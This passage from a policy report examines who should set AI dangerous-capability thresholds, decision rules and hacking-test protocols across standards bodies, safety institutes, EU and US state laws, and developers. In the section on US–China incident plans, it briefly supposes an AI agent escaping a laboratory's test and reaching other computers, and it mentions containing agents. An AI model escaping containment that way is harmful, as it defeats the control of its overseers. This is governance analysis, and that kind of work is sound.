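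Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 applies a threshold called CB-2, which covers novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

The two thresholds concern different harms, so this does not show that Astra is the more dangerous model. They would be hard to compare even if both concerned hacking. OpenAI's definition is about a model working alone, while Anthropic's finding is about how much a model helps people, and these require different tests. Each company also uses its own tests and harnesses, and decides for itself what happens when a model crosses a threshold. An outside laboratory checking either judgement would first have to decide what "many" systems or "significant" help means.

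### Should a technical committee choose the number?

The AI Standards Hub argues that acceptable risk is a political question, which counts against letting a standards committee set thresholds. Voters can remove a legislator who accepts too many hospital break-ins, but not the experts in an ISO working group. Countries may also have good reasons to set different thresholds. One whose hospitals run old software might want a lower threshold than one with well-defended networks. Roberts and Ziosi also found that large companies can place staff on several national committees, so developers could help set the limits for their own models.

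The reply is that a test method without a threshold does not constrain developers. A developer could run the test perfectly, publish a score of 80 per cent and still release the model. If neither committees nor legislators set a threshold, the developer will, and it has the most to gain from a high one. Committees in other fields do sometimes write limits into standards, such as a minimum accuracy for medical devices.

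A committee can't avoid value judgements when it chooses the test method, either. In the earlier example with planted security flaws, a model scored 40 per cent with one attempt at each program and might have scored 65 with ten. If the threshold is 50, the committee's choice of how many attempts to allow could determine whether the model crosses it. A threshold therefore means little unless it is stated with the exact protocol.

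This is a good argument against standards that ignore thresholds, but a weaker one for letting the committee set them. A standard could instead require whoever has the authority to set the threshold to write it down before the test, name the version of the protocol it belongs to, and say what happens when a result is close to it.

### When the score is close to the threshold

Suppose the threshold is 50 per cent, the model scores 47, and the margin of error is 4.5 points. Someone who looks only at the score would say that the model is below the threshold, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 42.5 to 51.5, so the test has not ruled out that the model's true score is above it.

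Both are applying a decision rule, which specifies how to turn an uncertain measurement into a verdict. The table compares three rules. The last two columns show how often each rule would give the wrong verdict if testers repeated the test many times, assuming the scores follow a bell curve.

| Rule | Scores that require action | Verdict on 47 | Chance of missing a model whose true score is 52 | Chance of a false alarm for a model whose true score is 47 |
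|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only: act if the score reaches 50 | 50 or more | No action | 19% | 10% |
| Cautious: act unless the whole interval is below 50 | 45.5 or more | Act | 0.2% | 74% |
| Proof: act only if the whole interval is above 50 | 54.5 or more | No action | 86% | Under 0.1% |

The cautious rule almost never misses a model that has crossed the threshold, but it would restrict about three-quarters of models whose true score is 47. That may be acceptable if the restriction is a few weeks of closer monitoring, but it is much harder to defend if a useful model is kept off the market. Choosing the rule therefore means deciding which mistake is worse, and it raises the same political question as choosing the threshold.

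The rule also affects how well developers test. Under the proof rule, a developer gains from a sloppy test, because with a margin of 10 points a model could score 59 without anyone having to act. Developers have a reason to test more precisely under the cautious rule. A test with 2,000 tasks, like the one in the earlier example, has a margin of 2.1 points, so the same score of 47 would give an interval from 44.9 to 49.1, below the threshold under all three rules. When a result is close, a sensible first response is often to run more tasks, provided that the developer holds back the release in the meantime.

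In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out a threshold crossing. This resembles the cautious rule, although the company was applying it to a description rather than a score.

None of these rules corrects for a harness that limits the model's performance. An error as large as the one in GPT-5.6 Sol's first ARC-AGI-3 score would far exceed any of the margins in the example, so a cautious rule also needs a best-effort run.

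Under ISO/IEC 17025, laboratories in other fields must already document the decision rule they use when they declare that a product meets a specification. Evaluators of AI models could do the same now, regardless of who sets the threshold.

### Which laws and policies rely on agreed methods?

Legislators and governments have begun to require or encourage tests and audits without waiting for agreed methods. The table shows the position in December 2026.

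| Law or policy | Status | Subject of the test or audit | Yardstick | Who could supply what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | The most capable general-purpose models | State-of-the-art protocols, with the voluntary Code as a guide | European Commission, through the Code or a request to the standards bodies |
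| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits from 1 January 2028 | A large developer's compliance with its safety duties | Mainly the developer's own framework | Standards bodies, institutes or auditors |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | A large developer's framework and reports; no compulsory audit | The developer's own framework | A new state office, with help from a university centre |
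| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026; criteria due by 1 January 2028 | AI systems whose developers volunteer | Methods that each verifier proposes | Verifiers, subject to approval by a state agency |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026; register due by 1 January 2029 | The auditors themselves | Rules on independence and conduct | Others, since it regulates auditors and not test methods |
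| Executive Order 14409 | Signed 2 June 2026; testing framework finalised in August but undisclosed | Advanced cyber capabilities | A classified threshold | National Security Agency, with other federal agencies |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026; voluntary | Companies' internal controls | No agreed test method | Possibly CAISSI or the auditors |

### The European Union: a duty to use standardised protocols

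The EU has the strongest powers of any government in the table. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". That duty began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. The Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

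Until a harmonised standard exists, developers can follow the Code of Practice. Under the Code, each developer defines the levels of risk it will accept, but should include a safety margin for uncertainty. A developer that used the score-only rule, which makes no allowance for error, would find it hard to show that it had followed that part of the Code.

Suppose a developer sets a threshold of 50 per cent and reports a score of 45, but the AI Office tests the same model and gets 55. The two results lead to opposite conclusions, yet they might differ only because the AI Office allowed more attempts. Without an agreed protocol, each side could defend its own number.

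### Illinois: audits against the developer's own plan

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies its main duties to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 1 January 2028, each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, and must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), neither California nor New York requires such audits.

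The legislators decided how much harm counts as catastrophic. The law covers risks that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. But it requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material" and sets no probability or test score. Each developer defines its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

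An audit could therefore penalise the more careful company. Suppose one developer promises to add safeguards when a model solves 30 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, and another promises to do so at 70 per cent. The first builds a model that scores 35 per cent and adds the safeguards a month late, while the second builds one that scores 65 per cent and adds none. The auditor would have to report the first developer's delay but would find that the second had kept its promise.

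Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial auditing, such standards set out how auditors gather evidence, while separate accounting standards set out how a company should draw up its accounts. Model testing has no equivalent of the accounting standards. An auditor can therefore confirm that a developer ran the tests in its framework, but has no agreed document for judging whether those were the right tests.

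Critics of compulsory audits have also asked who would carry them out. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* quotes state representative Daniel Didech, who answered by pointing to a growing number of small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms. He may be right that these firms exist, but two competent firms could still judge the same developer by different criteria.

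Illinois lets auditors see unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, and bars the developer from making their pay depend on the result. The auditor's report must describe its methods, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days. If auditors report in enough detail, others could compare their methods, and a common approach might develop from practice before any committee adopts one. But the first reports will come in 2028 at the earliest.

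### New York: penalties for breaking a promise

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines large developers the same way Illinois does and requires a similar framework. Each developer must explain in detail how it uses national and international standards and defines its own thresholds. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

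These penalties make developers' promises more credible, but they also give developers a reason to promise less. A company that commits to a threshold of 50 per cent and the cautious rule takes on more legal risk than one that says it will "consider all relevant evidence". Requiring developers to explain their thresholds in detail limits such vagueness only if the state enforces the requirement.

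New York now has several bodies that could do so. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services, implements the RAISE Act. It had opened a portal by late November, and large developers must register by 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) reports that on 17 November the state's attorney general announced a unit to lead enforcement.

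The missing methods might come from a new research centre at Binghamton University. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* says that the centre will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review developers' frameworks. It has $55 million in donations and capital, several times CAISSI's annual budget, although the article doesn't specify how many years the money has to last. DIGIT can also make rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). If the centre found that developers' thresholds were too vague to check, DIGIT could try to use that power to ask for clearer ones.

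### California: choosing the verifiers first

An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have set up a state commission to publish two sets of assessment standards, according to a California State Assembly committee paper. One set would have covered minimum legal compliance and the other a more advanced level of safety.

The legislature dropped the commission before passing the bill. According to the final text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) page, the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for approving "independent verification organizations". Applicants must show that they have competent staff and manage conflicts of interest, and must propose their own benchmarks and methods. The agency will consider existing standards when it writes the criteria, and will convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing companies.

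This lets verifiers try different methods while the science is immature. But developers might then choose the verifier with the easiest test. The agency could make this harder by requiring every applicant to run one common benchmark alongside its own methods.

Developers don't have to use a verifier. One reason to use one is that a court hearing a lawsuit over harm from an AI system can consider whether the developer went through an audit that followed a standard identified under the law, though the audit doesn't settle the case. An evaluation method could gain influence this way without any legislature requiring it.

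From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit covered by AB 1405 without registering with the state, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors must follow rules on independence, and may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. The public can report misconduct.

According to a California Legislature analysis, opponents of the 2025 version, including the California Chamber of Commerce, argued that it would require audits before comprehensive standards or qualified auditors existed. The official summary of the final law describes duties for auditors but no general duty on developers to hire one, so the objection applies better to Illinois. Audits there begin on the same day that California's criteria for verifiers are due, and a year before California's register has to open.

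### Washington: a threshold that outsiders can't see

Unlike the states, the federal government has given itself the job of setting a threshold. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified benchmarking process for advanced cyber capabilities. A model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", a determination the NSA's director makes after consulting other officials.

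Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order rules out any compulsory licence or approval, so crossing the threshold does not limit a model's release. Thirty days is long enough to run automated attacks on practice networks, but probably not a trial with hundreds of novices.

On 3 August the White House said it had finalised the voluntary testing framework. The next day, Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not disclosed the document, the metrics or the date when companies would start using the framework.

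Secrecy has some advantages, partly because a developer that knew the exact threshold could tune a model to score just below it. But outsiders can't check whether the benchmark measures real hacking ability, and an auditor in Illinois can't use a threshold that the NSA keeps secret. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI also did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

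In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside check for errors. The order spreads the work of building the benchmark across several agencies, and NIST has a consulting role, but the NSA still makes the final decision.

The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as third-party assessors. They have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. But they do depend on the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the agency whose work they checked. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners, which NIST could do without revealing any test questions.

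Lawyers at Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), warn that the voluntary arrangements could become an expectation that companies will comply. If that happened, a secret threshold would affect when companies release their models, and a developer that disagreed with a result would have little public evidence to challenge it.

The White House accord of 29 September adds outside auditors but no legal duty. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. An auditor could confirm that a company has set up the committee and follows its own procedures. To judge whether the company was right to release a model that scored 47 per cent, the auditor would also need a threshold and a decision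 rule, and for now the company would probably have to supply both.

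## How could institutes and standards bodies divide the work?

An AI safety institute can test an unreleased model with its safeguards off, if the developer agrees. Its engineers can also rewrite a faulty test within days, but nobody outside the institute has to accept the new version. ISO and IEC have members in dozens of countries, a procedure for settling objections and a recognised place in trade law, but they have no models to test and rely on experts their members nominate.

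If a law relies on a test of a model's hacking ability, the test method has to be developed quickly and be widely agreed on. Proposals for achieving both differ mainly in who writes the method, who approves it and who may change it later.

### Fort's three models

Fort argued in 2024 that institutes were well placed to help write international standards because they had technical staff inside government, already worked with one another, and could bring together their countries' companies and researchers. She described three groups that might write standards and rated each on three qualities. Responsiveness is how quickly a group can write and revise a standard. Legitimacy depends on whether the relevant countries and a broad range of interested parties take part, without companies taking control. Expertise is the ability to write requirements specific enough to check objectively.

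| Model | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Fort's example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, with or without the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The global ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability (working out how a model reaches its answers) |

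The ratings are Fort's own judgements. She expected the three groups to work side by side on different kinds of standard. Enough has happened since 2024 to check some of these judgements.

### The Seoul signatories: a joint guide in seven months

Ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration in May 2024. In Fort's first model, their institutes would agree on standards through the International Network and could later submit them to ISO and IEC. The Network, formed that November, has almost the same members. It also includes Kenya, and two signatories, Germany and Italy, take part only through the EU.

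The Network's July 2026 guide to automated evaluations is the closest this arrangement has come to a trial. Work on the guide began in December 2025, when CAISI hosted the members and several companies in San Diego. On 30 January 2026 NIST released CAISI's draft, NIST AI 800-2, and two weeks later the Network published eight points of agreement and five open questions.

*International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, by Britain's AISI, lists the principles that members of the Network agreed on and the questions they left open. The members agreed, for example, that evaluators should report each evaluation separately and make the main findings understandable to non-specialists. These principles are sensible, but a tester couldn't use them to decide how many attempts to give a model. The open questions included what evaluators should do first when money is short and how flexible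 a report template should be. Britain, the Network's coordinator for 2026, took on the job of turning the list into detailed documents.

By July, members had written papers on three of the five questions. Singapore covered how to test a whole AI system instead of only the model, Canada covered what evaluators should disclose, and France covered priorities. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the French paper advises evaluators to first find out which decision their work will inform and which results would change it. They can then start with a light test and run deeper ones only if it finds something. The members met again in Seoul as they completed the guide. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published its copy, *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), on 24 July.

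The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science produced a 20-page guide seven months after the first meeting, which supports Fort's rating of "high" for responsiveness. However, the members had chosen the kind of test on which agreement was easiest, and they started from a national draft, NIST's AI 800-2. The Network cites AI 800-2 as an initial public draft, so the guide may need changes if the final version differs. Starting from an American text saved time, but it also gave the American member more influence over the result than the other nine had. NIST openly wants this influence and expects CAISI's work in the Network to promote practices that "reflect American values".

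Fort rates the legitimacy of this model as low in her table, but in her text she writes only that a small membership might "slightly" reduce it. The low rating seems more accurate, because the Network has one African member and none from Latin America. It planned to hold its February meeting at a summit in India, which is not a member and so has no vote on what the ten members publish.

Fort was only partly right to expect that most institutes, above all the British one, would need a wider mandate before they could take on standards work. Britain then coordinated the drafting of the guide while its institute remained mainly a testing body, so writing a guideline apparently didn't require a new mandate. Agreeing on common safety thresholds, Fort's own example, would probably require one. The guide doesn't attempt this because it leaves the interpretation of results out of scope.

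In Fort's model, the members would next offer the guide to ISO and IEC. In its announcement, AISI mentions no plan to do so, only a need for continued coordination with standards bodies. The guide's bibliography lists 27 works, none of them from ISO or IEC. Standards bodies have had little time to act, though. If a national body had proposed the guide as a project on the day Australia posted it, the 12-week ballot on the proposal alone would have lasted until mid-October. A quicker route would be a Publicly Available Specification, which needs only a simple majority.

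The Network plans to write its next guidance mainly on agents. It will find it harder to produce this guidance quickly, because laboratories disagree about how to choose a harness.

### The United States and China

Fort's second model would bring together the United States and China, which her first model leaves out. She argued that a small group can negotiate quickly and that both countries have experts who know AI and the standards process. She thought they would be well suited to working on plans for handling incidents, because such plans can build trust. With such a plan, each side would know whom to call and what the other was likely to do if an AI agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory's test and reached American computers.

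The model needed strong political support, which Fort hoped might form before the AI summit in France in February 2025. In September 2026, about 19 months later, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, according to Axios. This is the same subject as Fort's example, but the channel is for reporting incidents and doesn't set a standard for handling them. Her "medium" rating for responsiveness looks generous so far.

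American agencies meanwhile wrote their own practices for handling incidents. Executive Gov reported in October that the document covers five phases, from preparing to reporting, and advises developers to confirm that they have contained an agent before letting it resume work. CAISI wrote it with two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, and a task group in NIST's consortium gave outside feedback. Chinese officials may be reluctant to adopt a text that the NSA helped to write.

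Fort assumed that a small forum would ease American suspicion, because much of that suspicion concerned China's conduct in large international organisations. American policy has since made rivalry with China part of CAISI's job, and NIST lists countering "authoritarian influence" among the aims of CAISI's work in the Network. CAISI would therefore be an awkward negotiator, and a different part of the government might do better.

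Leaving China out would also give its developers and regulators little reason to use a hacking test, since they would have had no part in agreeing it. The test would then provide no information about some of the world's most capable models. Of Fort's three groups, only the ISO and IEC subcommittee already includes both countries under rules that neither controls.

### Institutes as advisers to national delegations

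In Fort's third model, ISO and IEC keep their existing procedure and institutes contribute through it. An institute would advise the national body that casts its country's vote, and try to get its own staff into the working group as experts.

The British institute could send an expert to the group writing Part 8 of the testing series, which covers systems that turn text prompts into text. The group does not plan to set any minimum numbers. Few general standards experts could bring evidence like the joint hacking test, in which the uncertainty in the scores levelled off after about five attempts. The institute's expert could use it to argue that the document should at least recommend a minimum.

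Fort rates this group's expertise as low because the national bodies are general organisations, but that expertise depends a good deal on whom they nominate. The institutes' work has also begun to reach the committee by other routes, such as Singapore's proposal for Part 8. In June 2025, however, Roberts and Ziosi still described the links between institutes and standards bodies as weak, so Singapore's well-informed proposal may not be typical.

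The "high" rating for legitimacy fits the formal membership. Fort counted 39 participating members in August 2024, and Roberts and Ziosi counted 45 in 2025. But a vote does little for a country that abstains because it can't afford to send experts. Roberts and Ziosi recommend small, continuing grants for academics and for participants from poorer countries, and say few such grants exist. The "low" rating for responsiveness still fits, since the overview of AI testing took 45 months.

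Fort also hoped that institutes would protect delegations from industry capture by representing the public interest. This could work where a delegation otherwise depends on company experts. But she also wants working group experts to set national interests aside, and CAISI has promised to advocate for American ones. The EU AI Office would have to persuade the national bodies of EU countries one by one, because the EU is not a participating member of the subcommittee.

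Nor would advisers solve the problem of paywalls, since ISO and IEC would still own the text and sell it.

### Institutes writing the first draft

An institute could also write most of a standard before the committee starts, as NIST does in its zero drafts pilot. NIST proposes topics, publishes an outline, collects comments, writes a full draft and revises it. It then submits the text to a standards body, whose members may still change or reject it.

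People who need AI standards want them quickly, but they also want contributions from people who don't normally attend standards meetings. NIST is trying to meet both of these conflicting demands. According to NIST, anyone can comment by email, and organisations can host sessions where NIST staff listen to their members. A hospital's safety officer, for example, could influence a draft in an afternoon without joining a national committee.

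The process has been slow so far. NIST announced the pilot in March 2025 and chose two of four possible topics. It released the first full draft, on public documentation for models and datasets, 16 months later. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) gives 16 September as the deadline for comments. NIST planned to revise the draft at least once after that before submitting it. The other draft, on testing and evaluation, was still an outline at the end of July.

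Even a perfect draft would then have to go through the formal procedure, which usually takes 38 weeks of ballots and comments, or 24 if the committee could skip both the committee draft and the final ballot. Any substantial time saving would have to come from the working group's drafting, which has no fixed length and took up most of the time on Europe's first harmonised AI standard. Nobody can tell how much time the pilot saves until a zero draft goes through a committee.

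The testing draft would be of limited help for the hacking test because it will not focus on particular methods. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory is responsible for the drafting, not CAISI, so the people who test frontier models and the people who draft standards are in different units of the same agency. A draft from a single government may also meet resistance. National bodies that would accept a text from ten institutes might treat the same text as an American proposal if only NIST's name were on it.

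### A stable standard and a changing specification

Roberts and Ziosi suggest that the standard set out general rules and procedures, and that a separate specification contain the technical details. Methods for testing AI change too quickly for a committee to keep those details up to date. Manufacturers of shipping containers don't need a separate specification, because a standard that gives the dimensions and required strength is enough to build and test a container.

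For the hacking test, an ISO standard might require testers to repeat every task, report all attempts and name the harness. The specification might then require ten attempts, each limited to 2.5 million tokens, and a particular version of the harness. ISO and IEC would deal with "trailing-edge" questions, which experts have largely settled, and institutes or industry groups would deal with "leading-edge" ones. Roberts and Ziosi want standards bodies to use those groups as "regulatory intermediaries", organisations that turn a general rule into something a company can follow or an inspector can check.

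Roberts and Ziosi considered replacing the old standards bodies altogether, as happened with the internet, where ISO tried to write the standards but lost out to a newer group, the Internet Engineering Task Force. But computer makers had a strong reason to agree on standards, because machines that follow different rules can't exchange data. AI developers don't have that reason, since they can go on selling their models even if they test them differently. Roberts and Ziosi conclude that AI testing needs outside pressure, which the older bodies can help to apply because governments already rely on them and they have certification schemes.

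The arrangement depends on how the standard refers to the specification. If it names a dated version, say the one from March 2027, national bodies would know exactly what they were voting for, but the details could be out of date within a year. If it refers to the latest version, the details would stay current, but the institute could change what companies have to do without another vote. A compromise would let the institute change some things, such as the tasks and the token limit, and require a ballot for others, such as whether cheating counts as failure.

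The oldest objection to institutes writing such documents is duplication. Araujo and colleagues recorded it in 2024, and Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees complained of too many overlapping texts. A laboratory that runs automated tests can already consult AI 800-2 and the Network's guide, and Part 8 will add a third document. The first two overlap on purpose, since the guide builds on the AI 800-2 draft and adds advice on elicitation. Conflicting texts would be a more serious problem, because a developer could then choose the most lenient one, a practice known as forum shopping. The standard or a regulator would therefore have to state which specification applies for each purpose.

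An institute may also lose its political support. On 12 October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to the director of its science and technology office and the National Cyber Director, whom the Commerce Secretary had invited to help manage the centre six months earlier. A White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. The move might give the centre more influence, but a lasting standard needs someone to maintain the specification through several changes of government. Fort's ratings don't cover this risk. Putting the Network in charge of the specification would reduce the risk if at least two members kept the software and the tasks and had the staff to update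 them.

Poorer countries would gain less from this arrangement than from a purely formal one. They could vote on the standard, but most would have no say in the specification, where many of the important choices would be made. The Network could publish each draft specification for comment and respond to the comments, as an ISO committee must. That would add some weeks, but far fewer than a ballot would.

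### What if developers write first?

Developers have already begun to write their own guidance. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share good practice on the safety of their most advanced models. Roberts and Ziosi list the Forum and MLCommons among the groups whose guidance, technical reports and benchmarks often work like standards in practice. Such groups work faster than ISO and are closer to the companies that build the models.

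Developers have the advantage that they can test a model during training and know which settings bring out its best performance. They can also find faults that outside experts have missed, as OpenAI did when it audited programming benchmarks. MLCommons and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society together, have liaison status with the ISO and IEC committees on AI, so a text that starts in industry already has a way into the formal process.

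But an industry group would be writing the test that its own members have to pass. Suppose the group must decide whether to give models one attempt or ten, and a score of 50 or more obliges a developer to delay a release. A member whose model scores 40 with one attempt and 65 with ten has a reason to prefer one attempt. The group might still choose ten, because its members want early warning of a dangerous model or fear for their reputation. Outsiders could not tell whether it had chosen for those reasons or for convenience.

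The American government is considering giving industry a larger role. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, may permit leading companies to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. In American finance, such organisations write rules for stockbrokers, but a government regulator must approve most of those rules. Without similar supervision, the AI companies would have the final say over their own standards. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House task force, has said that the government won't simply take companies' word for their safety work. According to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, the task force is looking at ways to verify the companies' claims independently.

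Capture is also a risk in the other arrangements. Companies can place staff on several national committees at ISO and IEC. Institutes depend on developers for access, and Araujo and colleagues note concern that this close relationship could affect the institutes' impartiality. For example, an institute that proposed ten attempts might worry that a developer would be slower to share its next model.

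One easy safeguard is to publish who asked for what. Roberts and Ziosi found very little public information about who proposes and drafts formal standards. NIST puts all comments on its zero drafts on the public record, so a reader can see whether the company that wanted fewer attempts also had a model close to the limit. Developers could still supply evidence and even first drafts, as long as people who don't sell models made the final choice.

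### One hacking test, from research to law

The table shows what would happen to the test with 100 planted flaws under each arrangement. Institutes would do most of the research in every arrangement except the last, in which developers would do most of it.

| Arrangement | Who writes the method | Who approves it | Who replaces old tasks | How it reaches the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | The institutes together | Members of the Network | The institutes | Each country cites the guideline |
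| United States and China | Negotiators from both sides | The two governments | Each side, for its own tests | Each government acts separately |
| Institutes as advisers | An ISO and IEC working group that includes institute staff | National bodies, by ballot | An institute, under the standard's rules | Laws cite the standard |
| Zero draft | NIST, then a working group | National bodies, by ballot | An institute, under the standard's rules | Laws cite the standard |
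| Standard and specification | ISO and IEC write the general rules, institutes the details | National bodies approve the rules, institutes the details | The institutes | Laws cite the standard, which names the specification |
| Developers first | A group such as the Frontier Model Forum | Its member companies | The companies | Contracts cite it, or a public body adopts it |

The research stage would look much the same under the first five. British engineers might write the 100 programs and try them on several models. Other institutes would then repeat the test and compare scores, as the Network has practised with agents. A standards body would have little to add at this point, because nobody yet knows which details matter.

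Next, someone has to write the method down and decide what to leave out. ISO and IEC sell their standards to anyone, so if a standard contained the 100 flawed programs, a developer could buy it and train a model on them. In the table, an institute therefore replaces the tasks even where a committee writes the method. NIST already keeps data private for its AITE programme, though not yet for hacking tests. If developers wrote the test, an outside body would need to hold the tasks so that developers couldn't train their models on them. The United States and China would be unlikely to show each other their best hacking tests, and could perhaps agree only on how to describe the results.

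Approval would take longest under arrangements that need ballots. Institutes might finish a guideline in seven months, as they did with the joint guide. If they then offered it to ISO and IEC, the formal procedure would add at least 24 weeks, and probably much more. But testers could use the guideline in the meantime, and the committee would learn from their mistakes, so Fort's first and third models work better in sequence than as alternatives.

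How much approval the test needs also depends on where it will be used. In Illinois, an auditor must follow generally accepted standards and best practices, so a respected guideline might be enough. In Europe, even an ISO standard would give a developer the presumption of conformity only if CEN and CENELEC adopted it and the European Commission cited the result. CEN and CENELEC have adopted some international standards and refused others. The Commission could act sooner by naming the specification in guidance on the Code of Practice, but this would not give developers the presumption. A Washington official who wanted to check a company's claims could use the test at once if the institute that held the tasks agreed to run it.

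In every arrangement, the legislature or regulator would still choose the threshold, but whoever replaces the tasks can accidentally change how capable a model must be to reach it. Suppose a law requires safeguards at a score of 50, and after a year the 100 programs leak onto the internet. The institute writes 100 new ones and runs both sets on ten models trained before the leak. Models that scored about 50 on the old set score about 40 on the new one, because the new flaws are harder to find. If the threshold stayed at 50, a model would have to be more capable than the legislature had intended before the safeguards applied.

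Exam boards have the same problem when they write a new paper each year, and they use statistical methods to link the old marks to the new ones. A formal standard could fix such a method for the hacking test. The institute could then replace the tasks as often as necessary, and the method would convert the 50 into a 40. The legislature would have to vote again only if it wanted to change how much risk it accepts.
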